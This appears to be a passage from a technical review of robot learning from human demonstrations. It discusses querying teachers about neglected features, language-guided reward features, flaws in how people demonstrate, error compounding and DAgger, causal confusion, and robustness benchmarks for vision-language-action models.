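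In Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying (ASQ), the robot asks the teacher for clarification. The software calculates how much each feature varies across the demonstrations and compares this with the variation from simulated teachers who either attended to the feature or ignored it. The comparison is necessary because a normal amount of variation in a cup's height might be a large amount for its tilt. A language model removes features that are unlikely to matter, such as the distance to a fork. The robot then tells the teacher which features they most likely neglected, saying for example "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and requests new demonstrations that focus on them.

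When the software learns from the combined data, it gives the feature that the robot named a high β in the new demonstrations and a low β in the original ones. It does the reverse for the other features.

In simulation, teachers gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of four features, then up to five more. When they neglected one feature, the robot recovered the intended reward better by asking about the feature it had detected as neglected than by asking about random features. When they neglected two, asking about detected features still worked better, but how much better depended on which two they neglected.

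Merker and colleagues then had 12 people guide a real arm by hand. The robot asked for demonstrations in three ways: without giving guidance, after showing how it would perform the task, or by naming the feature it was uncertain about. The researchers combined each person's demonstrations with a fixed initial set and measured how much the learned reward improved, on a scale normalised by the range of true rewards among the test trajectories. The learned reward improved by 0.021 when the robot named the feature, but worsened by 0.018 without guidance and by 0.016 after the robot had shown its behaviour.

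Most of the improvement seems to have come from the weighting. When the researchers weighted all the data equally, the demonstrations from people who had heard the feature's name also made the reward worse, by 0.017. When they applied the special weighting in all three conditions, naming the feature still did slightly better, but the differences were no longer statistically significant. The question was therefore useful mainly because it gave the robot a good reason to assume that people were attending to that feature, and to interpret their demonstrations accordingly. There is little evidence that the new demonstrations were better in themselves.

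Naming a feature changed how people demonstrated the task. Nearly all of them reported emphasising that feature, whereas people who had watched the robot often picked the wrong one. Those given the name also controlled the other features less tightly, which matches the assumption behind the weighting. But some took "uncertain about distance to the laptop" as a request to keep as far away as possible, while others took it as a request to show a safe working distance and brought the cup closer than before. The average distance hardly changed.

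The study also didn't test whether ASQ can tell indifference from neglect in real people, which is the hardest part of the problem. The researchers told participants at the start that all four features mattered, so nobody was indifferent to any of them, and the robot always named the right feature. Merker and colleagues suggest that a future robot could first ask whether a feature matters and request demonstrations only if it does, which seems the more natural order. Participants found the three methods about equally demanding. Five preferred hearing the feature named, five preferred watching the robot, and two preferred no guidance.

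### Letting the teacher say what matters

A teacher could also name the important features without waiting for a question, as in Hwang and colleagues' Masked IRL, which performs up to 15% better than earlier methods that learn rewards from language. But instructions can be as ambiguous as demonstrations, as when a person tells the robot to "stay away" without specifying from what.

Hwang and colleagues use the instruction and the demonstration to clarify each other. They give a language model both, along with the shortest path between the demonstration's start and end points, and ask it to explain why the teacher left that path. If the demonstration swings away from the table, the model rewrites "stay away" as "stay away from the table". If the demonstration avoids several objects, the model can return several instructions.

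In a simulated test with six preferences, the model's suggestions included the right instruction 76.4% of the time. When instructions were ambiguous, 47% of the measurements the model marked as relevant were irrelevant. Clarifying the instructions cut this to about 30%, but the model still missed roughly a tenth of the relevant measurements, as it had before. When the instructions were clear from the start, it missed none, although 21% of the measurements it marked were irrelevant.

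The full method was better at predicting which of two motions a person would prefer, even for preferences it had not seen in training. Its success rate was 21.4% higher than a method without clarification or masking. This figure is probably a little high, because the researchers trained on the most accurate of five rounds of clarification.

Masked IRL can only choose among measurements that the robot already has. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, a system from MIT and New York University that changes the list itself. Suppose the robot measures the cup's distance from a wooden bowl, and the teacher says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" FLEX sends the sentence to a language model, which edits the features in a fixed order:

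- ADD checks whether the existing features cover the complaint. If they don't, the model names a new one, distance from the laptop, and writes the code to calculate it.
- GENERALIZE looks for the intention behind the complaint and broadens features to match, so that distance from the laptop becomes distance from electronic devices.
- MASK removes features that no longer seem relevant, such as distance from the bowl.

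The robot then learns the weights from demonstrations in the usual way. This makes sense because a person can easily say that laptops matter, but would struggle to say how many extra centimetres the arm should travel to avoid them. The second step also helps with new objects, which are a problem for all the methods based on motion or fixed features. A robot that has learned to protect "electronic devices" can keep coffee away from a tablet that was never in a demonstration.

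The developers tested FLEX in a simple grid world with seven kinds of faulty feature list, scoring the learned behaviour from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (best). FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on all seven. When the list needed all three edits, FLEX scored 0.99, compared with 0.69 for a method that only adds features and 0.83 for one that starts with a long list and only removes them. Asking the language model to rewrite the whole list at once produced scores from 0.64 to 0.99. Performance therefore depends both on the edits and on making the model consider them one at a time.

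In a harder simulation, a seven-joint arm carrying coffee, a lit candle or a bowling ball received five corrections in a row, and the objects on the table changed after each one. FLEX learned the intended reward after one or two corrections and kept it. The other methods got worse as they accumulated irrelevant features.

Twelve people then typed their own corrections while watching a simulated arm. The arm was simulated because some of the rival methods made the real one move erratically. Participants rated FLEX significantly higher than the add-only method for performance, understanding what they meant and avoiding unintended effects. Compared with the remove-only method, only the difference in understanding was significant. The developers later combined these corrections with expert demonstrations on a real arm, and FLEX again recovered the intended reward. But no participant corrected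 a physical robot and saw it respond, and the researchers had assigned the preferences that participants worked towards.

Those preferences were also common ones, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. FLEX relies on the language model's common sense to guess the intention behind a sentence, and its developers expect this to fail for personal or counterintuitive wishes. A teacher may worry about a borrowed laptop but not about their own old phone, and FLEX would probably protect both. FLEX also ignores what a sentence implies about the weights. If the teacher says "Stay even further away from the laptop", the robot already has the right feature, but the teacher still has to show it how much further to stay.

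## Whether people demonstrate what they mean

Asking a teacher what matters helps only if the demonstrations that follow reflect the answer. People forget requirements, are limited by their own strength and the arm's joints, and misjudge what the robot learns from a recording. Most of the evidence comes from small studies in which students taught an arm for about an hour, and it suggests that demonstrations often reflect the teacher's intent poorly.

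Forgetting is easiest to see in the keyframe experiment by Akgun and colleagues, where people often left out the positions that would have taken the arm around an obstacle. Fourteen of the 34 participants taught a keyframe skill that only partly succeeded, a grade that included reaching the goal but hitting something on the way. Nobody had told them to avoid collisions, so some may have accepted them, and the recording doesn't show whether a teacher forgot the obstacle or didn't mind the arm touching it.

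Repeating the demonstration rarely helped. When people taught whole trajectories, 15 of the 20 who gave a single demonstration succeeded completely, compared with 1 of the 14 who gave several. The failures probably prompted the extra demonstrations rather than resulting from them, since people could watch the robot after each attempt and teach again if it went wrong. But the software blended all of a person's demonstrations into one motion, so a bad first attempt still affected the result.

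Editing seemed to work better. In a later part of the experiment, 22 participants could step through the stored positions and change, add or delete them. Sixteen edited their own first attempt, and six of those succeeded completely. When all 22 started from a ready-made skill that slightly missed its target, 14 succeeded. Everyone did these parts last, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Still, it is plausible that people find it easier to see what is wrong with a motion than to produce a correct one from scratch. Learning from pushes relies on the same assumption.

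### Practice and training

Aliasghari, Ghafurian and colleagues studied practice without instruction in *How Non-experts Kinesthetically Teach a Robot over Multiple Sessions*. Twenty-eight people with no experience of teaching robots guided a humanoid's arm through four cleaning tasks in each of five sessions. Most became faster and more successful, and they reported less effort in later sessions. Those whose success improved also used both hands on the arm more often. But the participants fell into three groups: people who did well throughout, people who improved, and people who kept doing badly.

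In *Quantifying Demonstration Quality for Robot Learning and Generalization*, Sakr, Li and colleagues (2022) point out that most learning methods assume optimal demonstrations, but real users often don't give them. In their two-session experiment, 12 of 27 people gave good demonstrations from the start, while the others did so only in the second session. A single-session study may therefore underestimate what many people could teach a robot they owned.

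People also have to decide which situations to demonstrate. In *How Can Everyday Users Efficiently Teach Robots by Demonstrations?*, Sakr, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked 24 novices to teach an arm to trace a path through a flat maze from anywhere in a starting area. The novices used a joystick, but people guiding an arm by hand also have to choose where to demonstrate. Nineteen began by covering the starting area with a grid of demonstrations, and two others chose points at random and gave 18 and 23 demonstrations.

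The training showed people where the robot most needed help. After each demonstration, the software tried the learned motion from every starting point. It scored each attempt by how far from the target it ended and how much of it hit a wall or left the workspace. It used these scores to calculate entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A headset then displayed the uncertain places over the real board. After three rounds, people taught the task again without help.

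The median number of demonstrations fell from six or seven to four, and people gave most of these at the corners of the starting area. Teaching efficiency, the share of starting points the robot could handle divided by the number of demonstrations, more than doubled. Efficiency stayed high on a reversed version of the task that nobody had practised. Every participant received some form of the training, so the experiment can't separate its effect from that of practice.

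The method needs a test of success to find where the robot fails. In the maze, the researchers had already specified that the arm must reach the target and avoid the walls. An equivalent test for the coffee task would have to include the distance from the laptop, which is part of what the demonstration was supposed to convey. Such training can therefore help a teacher cover more cup and coaster positions, but it won't uncover a requirement that nobody has stated.

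### How the teaching method changes the motion

A teacher's intended motion reaches the robot only through some physical method of control. Li and colleagues, who compared hand guidance with a virtual-reality controller and a 3D mouse on the drawer, glass and hand-sanitiser tasks, write this as

recorded behaviour ~ φ_x(π_H(s), ρ).

Here π_H(s) is what the person would do in situation s, ρ is the physics of the scene, and φ_x is the distortion that teaching method x adds. For example, joysticks make straight lines easy, so a straight stretch in a joystick recording may reflect the joystick more than what the teacher wanted.

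Li and colleagues had one person give 100 demonstrations with each method on each task. To keep the comparison fair, the person practised all three methods equally beforehand and switched method every ten demonstrations. The researchers then trained a diffusion policy on each set of demonstrations and tested it 20 times, half of them in arrangements outside the training range. Hand guidance did best on every task except the pump, where replay had not preserved the force.

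Consistency may be part of the explanation. For each recorded action a, the researchers found the most similar arm positions in the data and averaged the actions taken there to get ā. The mean of (a − ā)² is low if the teacher acted similarly whenever the arm was in a similar position. This mean was lower for hand-guided data on the drawer and the glass, which gives a policy a clearer pattern to copy. Teleoperated data covered a wider range of positions, which should help when the arm drifts somewhere new.

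Twelve students, half of them experienced in training robot policies, also tried all three methods. They needed less practice to feel confident with hand guidance and rated it as less mentally demanding and less frustrating, but also as the most physically demanding. Most would choose it to make an arm do a particular task, but most would choose teleoperation to collect a large dataset. Someone teaching an arm one job at home has less reason to prefer teleoperation.

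Li and colleagues suggest combining a small number of hand-guided demonstrations with a larger number from the virtual-reality controller. On the drawer and the glass, the best policies trained on mixed data did 20% better on average than those trained on one kind. On the glass alone, however, a hundred mixed demonstrations gave 75% success and a hundred hand-guided ones gave 70%, a difference of only one trial in 20. The stronger argument for mixing is that it gets similar results to pure hand guidance with less physical work.

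Vanc and colleagues tested more teachers but trained no policies. Their eight participants recorded 168 demonstrations, which the robot replayed more than 600 times in all:

| Successful replays | Picking a peg | Measuring with a probe | Wrapping a cable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand guidance | 88% | 83% | 58% |
| Joystick | 99% | 80% | 53% |
| Hand gestures | 93% | 72% | 49% |

The researchers judged about 4% of the demonstrations unsafe because a replay could have damaged the robot or the task board. They recorded only one replay of each unsafe demonstration and counted it as a failure. Most of the other failures came from slipped grasps, badly aligned probes, incomplete wrapping and forgotten final steps. People generally understood the goal, yet about four in ten hand-guided cable recordings failed on replay. A robot that uses such a recording to infer what its teacher wanted is relying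 on a motion that doesn't achieve the teacher's goal.

A successful replay is also weak evidence that the teacher conveyed the goal, because nothing in the scene had moved, so the robot did not have to generalise. If a teacher carrying coffee happened to clear the laptop by a centimetre, the replay would succeed just as well as one with a safe margin.

Other comparisons are less favourable to hand guidance. In *Towards an intuitive industrial teaching interface for collaborative robots*, Dall'Alba and Boriero (2025) had 20 people of varied build program assembly tasks by hand and with a video-game controller. The controller took longer, but it produced shorter paths with fewer waypoints and lower contact forces, and the results depended less on the person's physique. In *A Comparative Study of MR-Based Hand Gesture Control and Teach Pendant Programming*, Manoli, Mattera and colleagues report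 that people found mixed-reality gestures easier and less tiring than the usual ways of programming such arms, including hand guidance. By contrast, in *Towards Accessible Robot Control*, Smith and Kennedy (2024) describe a persistent gap between what people can achieve through teleoperation and by moving the robot directly, and say that inexperience widens it.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things and had different teachers. A demonstration with a short path and gentle contact may not replay more reliably or train a better policy. The policy results in favour of hand guidance came from one well-practised person's demonstrations, while the controller did well among people of varied strength and size. Hand guidance is probably the best choice only for people who can move the arm comfortably.

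### What people are unable to show

Even with gravity compensation, the teacher has to push the arm's mass, so a smaller or weaker person may take an easier path. Someone sitting at the desk may not be able to swing the arm as far from the laptop as they would like.

The arm's joints cause another difficulty, because a person who is thinking about the cup also has to manage an elbow and a wrist that don't bend like their own. Vanc and colleagues note that people can lead the arm into a posture that completes the current movement but makes the next one awkward. If the wrist reaches its limit halfway along the desk, the teacher may have to tilt the cup to continue. *Characterizing Input Methods* (2019), a paper on ways of giving robots demonstrations, cites earlier work suggesting that hand guidance gives a distorted picture of how people naturally assemble things. The robot may therefore learn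 how people cope with its arm instead of how they would do the job themselves.

People also have limited attention while demonstrating. When Ajanović and colleagues had people teach the whole milk-carton task in one go, the arm moved too close to other objects in 14% of trials, compared with 3% when people taught it in parts. The difference is only about six trials versus one, but the same lapse beside a laptop would look as if the person didn't care how close the arm came to it.

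### Comparing people with what they could have done

A robot could mistake these errors for preferences. In *I Know What You Meant*, Jonnavittula and Losey (2020) propose that the robot should consider which demonstrations this particular person could have given, which they call the person's choice set. In their example, someone wants an arm to carry coffee upright, but with a joystick they can't avoid spilling at least three-quarters of it. A robot that compares this demonstration with every motion the arm could make finds many that spill less, and concludes that the person wanted to spill coffee. If the person could otherwise only have spilled more, the same demonstration would suggest that they wanted to keep the cup upright.

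The calculation is the same as in inverse reinforcement learning, except that Z, the sum over possible paths, includes only the paths in the choice set. In the earlier example, the arm could go straight over the keyboard (A), take a moderate detour (B) or take a wide one (C), and the teacher demonstrated B. With all three paths in the sum, the robot assigned a 75% probability to moderate concern for the laptop and only 12% to strong concern. If the teacher can't push the arm as far as C, then C is left out of the sum, and moderate and strong concern again become equally likely, at 47% each. This result was an error when the software had failed to sample C, but it is correct here because the teacher couldn't have demonstrated C.

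The change affects what the robot does. In the first case, the average reward over the possible weights is about −1.82 for B and −2.00 for C, so the robot copies the teacher. In the second case, it is about −2.06 for B and −2.00 for C, so the robot takes the wide detour that the teacher couldn't demonstrate.

The robot has to guess the choice set because it can't wait for people to reveal their limits when they are trying to show their best. Jonnavittula and Losey calculate that if a fairly careful teacher can either tilt a mug or flip it over, there is at most a 29% chance of seeing it flipped in 50 demonstrations. Their software therefore generates alternatives that the person could probably have produced. It adds small random errors to the demonstration, and it searches for similar motions that need fewer joystick commands and for others in which the commands change less.

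This approach tends to underestimate the choices people have, which Jonnavittula and Losey argue is the safer error. They prove that, with a perfectly rational teacher, a robot that overestimates the choices can become certain of the wrong reward, while one that underestimates them can at worst learn nothing. It learns nothing if the demonstration is the only choice on its list, because every reward then explains the demonstration equally well.

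Ten students tested the method with a joystick and a seven-joint arm. The researchers made each task impossible to demonstrate properly, for instance by linking the arm's movement across the table to its rotation so that the cup tilted. Given three to five demonstrations per task, the method estimated the intended reward more accurately than either a method that assumed people could do anything or one that considered only random errors. The robot's resulting behaviour was also closer to what people wanted, and participants preferred it.

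This is a good answer when the limits are real, as the experiment was designed to ensure. But some teachers who chose the moderate detour could have taken the wide one. In the example, if the robot wrongly excludes C, such a teacher loses 0.2 in reward because the path is unnecessarily long. A very worried teacher who couldn't reach C gains 0.4 from the same decision. Which error matters more depends on the task and on how often limits keep people from demonstrating what they want. The method would also need a new definition of "simpler" for hand guidance, where the input is a continuous push instead of joystick commands.

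### Teaching a long task in parts

Dividing a task into parts gives a person less to get right at once. Ajanović and colleagues had 16 people teach the milk-carton task both in parts and as a whole, and scored them by how few attempts they needed before the robot succeeded. Ten people did better teaching it in parts, five did better teaching it as a whole, and one did equally well both ways. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 30% of the time, and the difference in scores across the group was not significant either.

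Other results also suggest that teaching in parts helped. Errors occurred in 55% of trials taught in parts, compared with 76% when people taught the whole task, and the resulting motions were smoother. People could correct the robot in either version, but with the whole task they had trouble timing a correction and often kept hold of the arm until the end, replacing stretches that had been fine. One participant liked teaching in parts because a good beginning was safe, as if they could "save my work".

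Eight people preferred teaching in parts, six preferred the whole task, and two liked both. Teaching the whole task felt less physically demanding, while teaching in parts felt less rushed. Three people found it hard to decide where a part should end.

The coffee task would naturally divide into grasping the cup, carrying it and setting it down. The teacher could then give the laptop their full attention during the carry. But the cup must stay upright in every part after the grasp, and a teacher who concentrates on one part at a time could still neglect this requirement in another.

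### What teachers think the robot has learned

People choose what to demonstrate next based on what they believe the robot already knows. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) compares when robots learn with when their teachers think they learn. Some robots never update, some update once after all the teaching, and others update between attempts or continuously. The teacher can't see these updates and has to infer them from the robot's behaviour.

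In several of the 20 studies covered by one review, the robots learned nothing, but their scripted movements or the direction of their gaze gave a convincing impression that they were learning. People responded by exaggerating their actions and changing their timing, which had no effect on what the robot did later. When a robot was going to learn but showed no progress, people tended to give redundant demonstrations. The review covers a selection of very different studies, so it is better evidence that these misunderstandings occur than of how common they are.

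The robot in the cleaning experiment by Aliasghari and colleagues could not learn, but it gave people the impression that it had. At the end of each session it appeared to clean a table by itself, using one of three prepared motions that the experimenter had picked to match the person's success. The researchers did this to keep people motivated. It doesn't undermine the finding that people got better at guiding the arm, but the study can't show whether a robot would have learned more from their later demonstrations.

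Teachers can also misjudge their own progress. After the maze training, 8 of the 24 participants felt they had performed worse than before, although the group as a whole had improved greatly. One person had gone from 16 demonstrations to 4 and wasn't sure so few could be enough.

In the coffee task, a flawless replay could make a teacher too confident that the robot has understood the laptop and the coaster. A robot that had stored only the path would also curve its arm around the laptop and set the cup on the coaster. The teacher would learn more by moving the laptop, putting water in an old mug and asking the robot to try again.

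## What the robot does when conditions change

A teacher who moves the laptop and asks the robot to try again has changed an object's position. Other changes call for different responses. If the mug is red instead of white, the robot should do exactly what it did before. A fuller cup changes the physics, so the robot may have to move more slowly along the same path. "Set my drink on the mat" rewords the instruction but keeps the same goal, so the robot's behavior shouldn't change. If the instruction is "Put the cup on the shelf", the goal is new and the robot should put the cup somewhere else.

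These differences affect how to read test results. A robot that ignored its surroundings and repeated the motions it learned in training would do well whenever the right response is to carry on as before, but it would fail when someone moved an object or asked for something new.

### Four robots and a moved laptop

Suppose the teacher led the arm in a curve to the left of the laptop, and someone has since slid the laptop to the left, under that curve. The cup and the coaster are where they were. The table gives the likely behaviour of a simple robot of each kind, based on how the methods work:

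| What the robot learned from | What it does now | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A motion to adapt | Carries the coffee over the keyboard | The start and target are unchanged, so the formula reproduces the old curve |
| Evidence of a goal | Plans a new path that avoids the laptop | The penalty on closeness applies wherever the laptop is |
| Pushes during the task | Avoids the laptop if an earlier push taught it to; otherwise needs a push now | A push changes the weight on closeness, and the weight still applies in the new scene |
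| Demonstrated movements, with the goal stated in words | Probably follows the old curve over the keyboard and reaches the coaster | The instruction doesn't mention the laptop, and every demonstration curved left |

Each of these has exceptions. A task-parameterised model could shift its detour with the laptop if the teacher had moved the laptop between demonstrations. A robot that infers goals could fail if it had learned to avoid the old spot on the desk. More data doesn't always prevent such errors. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes experiments on three robot tasks in which people compared pairs of motions, and the learned rewards relied on the wrong causes even after many comparisons. But the robot with the stated goal could do better if its demonstrations had included many laptop positions.

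Inferring a reward has a clear advantage here, but only because someone gave the robot the distance to the laptop as a feature. A movement primitive with an added obstacle-avoidance term would avoid the laptop too. The most important factor seems to be whether the robot's description of the scene includes the laptop.

### How small errors grow

A robot can also get into unfamiliar situations through its own mistakes, even if nobody has touched the desk. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the standard bound on the damage. Suppose a cloned policy chooses a different action from the teacher with probability ε in the situations that the teacher visited. The task has T steps, and each step costs between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). Then

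robot's expected cost ≤ teacher's expected cost + T²ε.

The square arises because the robot can make its first mistake at any of T steps, and that mistake can spoil up to T steps. After a mistake, the robot may be somewhere that no demonstration covered, so its low error rate in training can't be used to predict what it will do next.

With a 1% error rate, the bound T²ε is 100 mistakes for a 100-step task. This is uninformative, because a 100-step task can't have more than 100 mistakes. For a ten-step task, the bound is 1 mistake out of a possible 10, which is useful.

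The bound describes the worst case, and the expected number of wrong steps can be much smaller. A robot that never recovered from its first mistake would spend an average of 37 of the 100 steps off course, compared with one if mistakes did not compound. Ross and colleagues also cite a sequence-prediction problem in which a second mistake can cancel the first, and their formula gives about 29 wrong steps for these values.

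Their remedy is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The robot first learns from ordinary demonstrations and then tries the task. The teacher says what they would have done in each situation the robot reached, including the ones it reached by mistake. The software adds these answers to the original data, trains a new policy on everything, and repeats the process. The guarantee becomes

robot's expected cost ≤ teacher's expected cost + uTε + a constant.

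Here ε is the error rate in situations the robot itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. If u is 1, the middle term for the 100-step task is 1 instead of 100, and doubling the length of the task only doubles it. But when a mistake can't be undone, such as spilling coffee into a keyboard, u can be as large as T, and then the bound is no better than before.

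DAgger is also demanding for the teacher. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) points out that the teacher must say what the robot should do in every state it visits, including states that a competent robot would never enter. People who do this while the robot is in control tend to react late and then overcorrect.

Spencer and colleagues instead let the person take over only when necessary. Their software learns from the person's actions and also treats the absence of an intervention as a sign that the robot is doing well enough. In driving experiments, it learned to avoid collisions from about one minute of human control, or a few hundred samples. But if the person looks away while the coffee passes over the laptop, the software will mistakenly count that path as acceptable.

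### Cues that accompany the right action

A policy can also rely on the wrong cue in familiar situations. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) explain this with a driving policy that sees both the road and the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the policy learns to brake when the light is on, which matches the demonstrations almost perfectly. When the policy drives, it doesn't brake for a pedestrian, because the light stays off until someone presses the brake. A policy that can't see the dashboard has to use the pedestrian as its cue, and it drives well.

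More information can therefore make a policy worse, because the policy may rely on an extra input that correlates with the right action without causing it. Testing the policy on unused demonstrations doesn't reveal the problem, because the light and the braking are still correlated there, and that correlation fails only when the policy is driving.

de Haan and colleagues tested this by adding the previous action to the inputs of policies for simple control tasks and video games. In the game Pong, the policy with the extra input predicted the expert's actions better on unused data but played worse. They also point to earlier results from a driving simulator:

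| | With the car's past positions | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on unused demonstrations (perplexity) | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Human interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

Robot demonstrations contain many such cues. One is the arm's last command, since repeating it is nearly always right in a smooth demonstration, except when the arm has to start, turn or stop. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls learning to repeat it the copycat problem. Cowling's arm, which stayed still because its demonstrations began with a pause, had a similar fault. The operator's hand in KineDex's training images was probably another misleading cue.

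To find the right cues, de Haan and colleagues train one network to act on any subset of its inputs. They then run it with different subsets to see which earn the most reward, or ask an expert about the situations where the choice of subset changes the network's action most. Asking the expert this way took far fewer questions than DAgger. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where people looked to guide the network towards what mattered to them.

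Causal confusion is still an unsolved problem. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), each form has so far needed its own fix or burdensome questions to an expert, and no fix has been shown to work on another form. Some researchers attribute the failures to the robot's accumulating errors instead of misleading cues. Collecting corrections while the robot is acting makes sense under either explanation.

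### Simulated tests with altered scenes

Most recent evidence on large models comes from LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks with 50 demonstrations each. The standard test scenes are almost identical to the training scenes, and many vision-language-action models succeed in more than 90% of trials. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, changed one aspect of these scenes at a time. Three of the ten models they tested show the range of results. OpenVLA is an early open model, OpenVLA-OFT is an improved version of it, and π0 is a predecessor of π0.5:

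| Change | OpenVLA | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5% | 94.2% | 97.1% |
| Camera viewpoint | 1.1% | 15.8% | 59.7% |
| Arm's starting posture | 4.1% | 6.6% | 37.2% |
| Object layout | 31.6% | 70.4% | 77.1% |
| Image noise | 19.3% | 79.4% | 76.7% |
| Lighting | 4.4% | 79.6% | 85.8% |
| Background | 25.3% | 78.5% | 92.4% |
| Reworded instruction | 26.8% | 61.0% | 81.5% |

Newer models do much better on this benchmark. *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) reports that π0.5 averages 85.7% across the altered scenes, and *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% for its own model, down from 98.2% in the original scenes. That model still has trouble with new viewpoints and large rearrangements of objects.

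*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on harder changes, such as swapping the positions of objects or asking for a different result. The models often reached for the place where an object had stood during training. When the researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing, the arm still made a grasping motion as if the bottle were there.

Singh and Kanjilal (2026), in *RageVLA*, compare published LIBERO-PRO results with those of their own, much smaller model. Averaged over the four groups of tasks, the success rates are:

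| Change | OpenVLA | π0.5 | RageVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | over 90% | over 90% | 96% |
| Object appearance | 93% | 96% | 72% |
| Reworded instruction | 97% | 96% | 93% |
| Surroundings | 68% | 53% | 86% |
| Swapped positions | 0% | 21% | 59% |
| New goal | 0% | 1% | 52% |

OpenVLA scores above 90% when replaying the training motion would work and zero when it wouldn't. Singh and Kanjilal also measured π0.5's success rate as the object it had to pick up moved further from its usual place. The rate fell from 100% to 91% at 7 centimetres, 60% at 14, 11% at 28 and zero at 35. RageVLA succeeded 87% of the time at 28 centimetres in the same direction.

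RageVLA learned from about 130,000 rearranged versions of the original demonstrations. For each one, the software placed the objects at random, kept the gripper's movement the same relative to the object it was handling, and simulated the result. RageVLA also receives a list of object positions. When the researchers gave it wrong positions but correct camera images, its success rate dropped from 97% to 22%, so it acts on the list. The results don't show whether the varied data or the list matters more, and the object detector recognises only LIBERO's objects.

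The software kept a rearranged demonstration only if the task succeeded at the end. In the coffee task, a path over the laptop's keyboard would also pass this check, so data generated this way could teach a robot to find a moved coaster without teaching it to avoid a moved laptop.

### Whether models followed altered instructions

High scores on reworded instructions are weak evidence that a model understands language, because a model that ignores the words will also score high. Fei and colleagues therefore gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction. Its success rate was largely unchanged on tasks that involved picking up a particular object, and dropped significantly only on long, multi-step tasks. When they asked models for tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, the success rate was close to zero, and the arm tended to fetch the soup.

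The near-zero scores for new goals on LIBERO-PRO are less reliable. Singh and Kanjilal found that the usual test program takes the instruction from a file name that stays the same when the goal changes, so the program gives the robot the old instruction but scores it against the new goal. In an independent test that they cite, π0.5 succeeded 4% of the time with the old instruction and 26% with the new one. RageVLA scored its 52% with the new instruction. *Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026) reports an average of 48% for its model on the same kind of change. So current models respond to new goals, but these three still fail about half the time or more.

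### Changes during the task and on real robots

Someone may also move the coaster while the arm is already on its way. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) covers 22 kinds of change made before the task and 20 made during it, and tests 17 policies on eight tasks. Four of them show the pattern:

| Policy | No change | Changed before the task | Changed during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 58.9% | 64.6% |
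| π0.5 | 93.3% | 66.7% | 73.8% |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 76.9% |
| LingBot-VA | 98.5% | 68.7% | 81.8% |

Success rates varied widely around these averages. LingBot-VA, the best policy at handling changes during the task, succeeded 57% of the time when the target location for the object moved before the task began, and 29% when it moved partway through. Success rates fell further when changes were combined. π0.5 succeeded 70% of the time with one change and 92.5% with another, but only 12.5% with both. If the two changes had caused failures independently, it would have succeeded about 65% of the time with both.

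Some of these failures are easy to fix. When an obstacle lay in the arm's path, π0.5 succeeded about 20% of the time. After the researchers trained it on altered versions of eight other tasks, with ten trajectories per task, its success rate rose to 96%. With a displaced camera, the same training raised its success rate from 8% to only 21%. The obstacle result is encouraging for the moved laptop, but the cases differ because, unlike an object that blocks the arm, a laptop under the cup doesn't stop the robot from completing its task.

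All of these benchmark results come from simulation, where researchers can change one thing at a time. Tests on real robots usually mix several changes. Figure's home trials, for example, changed the rooms and the objects together, so they don't show which change caused the failures. Li and Brock's test with a second door lock was more specific, and the robot succeeded only after a hand-guided correction.

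### Repairing a policy by hand

Correcting a robot while it works is a practical form of DAgger, and a person can do it by pushing the arm. Xu, Hou and colleagues fitted an arm with a handle and a force sensor in *Compliant Residual DAgger* (2025). The original policy keeps running while the person pushes. Like the robots that learn from pushes, the arm is springy. It gives way by about a centimetre for every 10 newtons, so the person can feel where the arm is heading.

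The CR-DAgger system records the difference between the policy's command and the corrected motion, along with the contact forces. A small network learns to predict that difference and the force the robot should apply. During later runs, the network adds its corrections to the commands of the original policy, which doesn't change.

The researchers tested the method on two tasks, using 150 original demonstrations and 50 corrected runs for each. Success at tipping books upright on a shelf rose from 40% to 100%, and success at fitting a belt around two pulleys rose from 20% to 70%. Each figure comes from 20 trials. When people took over completely instead of nudging the arm, the resulting policies succeeded 45 and 30 percentage points less often. Retraining the original policy on all the data hardly helped, and fine-tuning it on the corrections alone made it worse.

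One large round of corrections worked better than several small ones. After repeated updates, the robot always inserted its fingers too high and failed to flip the books. This seems to count against the theory behind DAgger, which relies on repeated rounds, but it may only reflect how the researchers updated this particular network.

*ReDex* (Li, Tabatabaee et al., 2026) applies a similar idea to a five-fingered hand. A policy trained in simulation first learns to coordinate the fingers, but not to handle real contact well. On the real hand, the operator selects a finger that is going wrong, and the controller makes only that finger soft enough to move while the policy continues to control the others. The software then shifts the corrected finger's targets to account for the force it applied, much as DexForce does, and trains a new policy on the corrected runs.

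The robot succeeded in flipping a block or a mobile phone in 7 of 50 trials before the repair and 43 of 50 afterwards. On a second task, rotating a screwdriver, its average progress towards a full turn rose from 26% to 95%.

For the block, 30 usable recordings took 2.4 minutes of guidance, compared with 13.2 minutes when a person guided the whole movement. The operator only had to pull the thumb back slightly at the right moment. Both times exclude failed attempts, resetting the object and checking the replays, so the total saving could be larger or smaller. The operator had to help for up to 84% of each screwdriver recording, compared with 24% for the block.

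CR-DAgger's method of adding corrections to an unchanged policy had worked on a robot arm but did poorly on the hand in this experiment. It flipped the block in 1 of 25 trials, compared with 4 for the unrepaired policy and 20 for ReDex. Li and colleagues think it had too few corrections to learn from.
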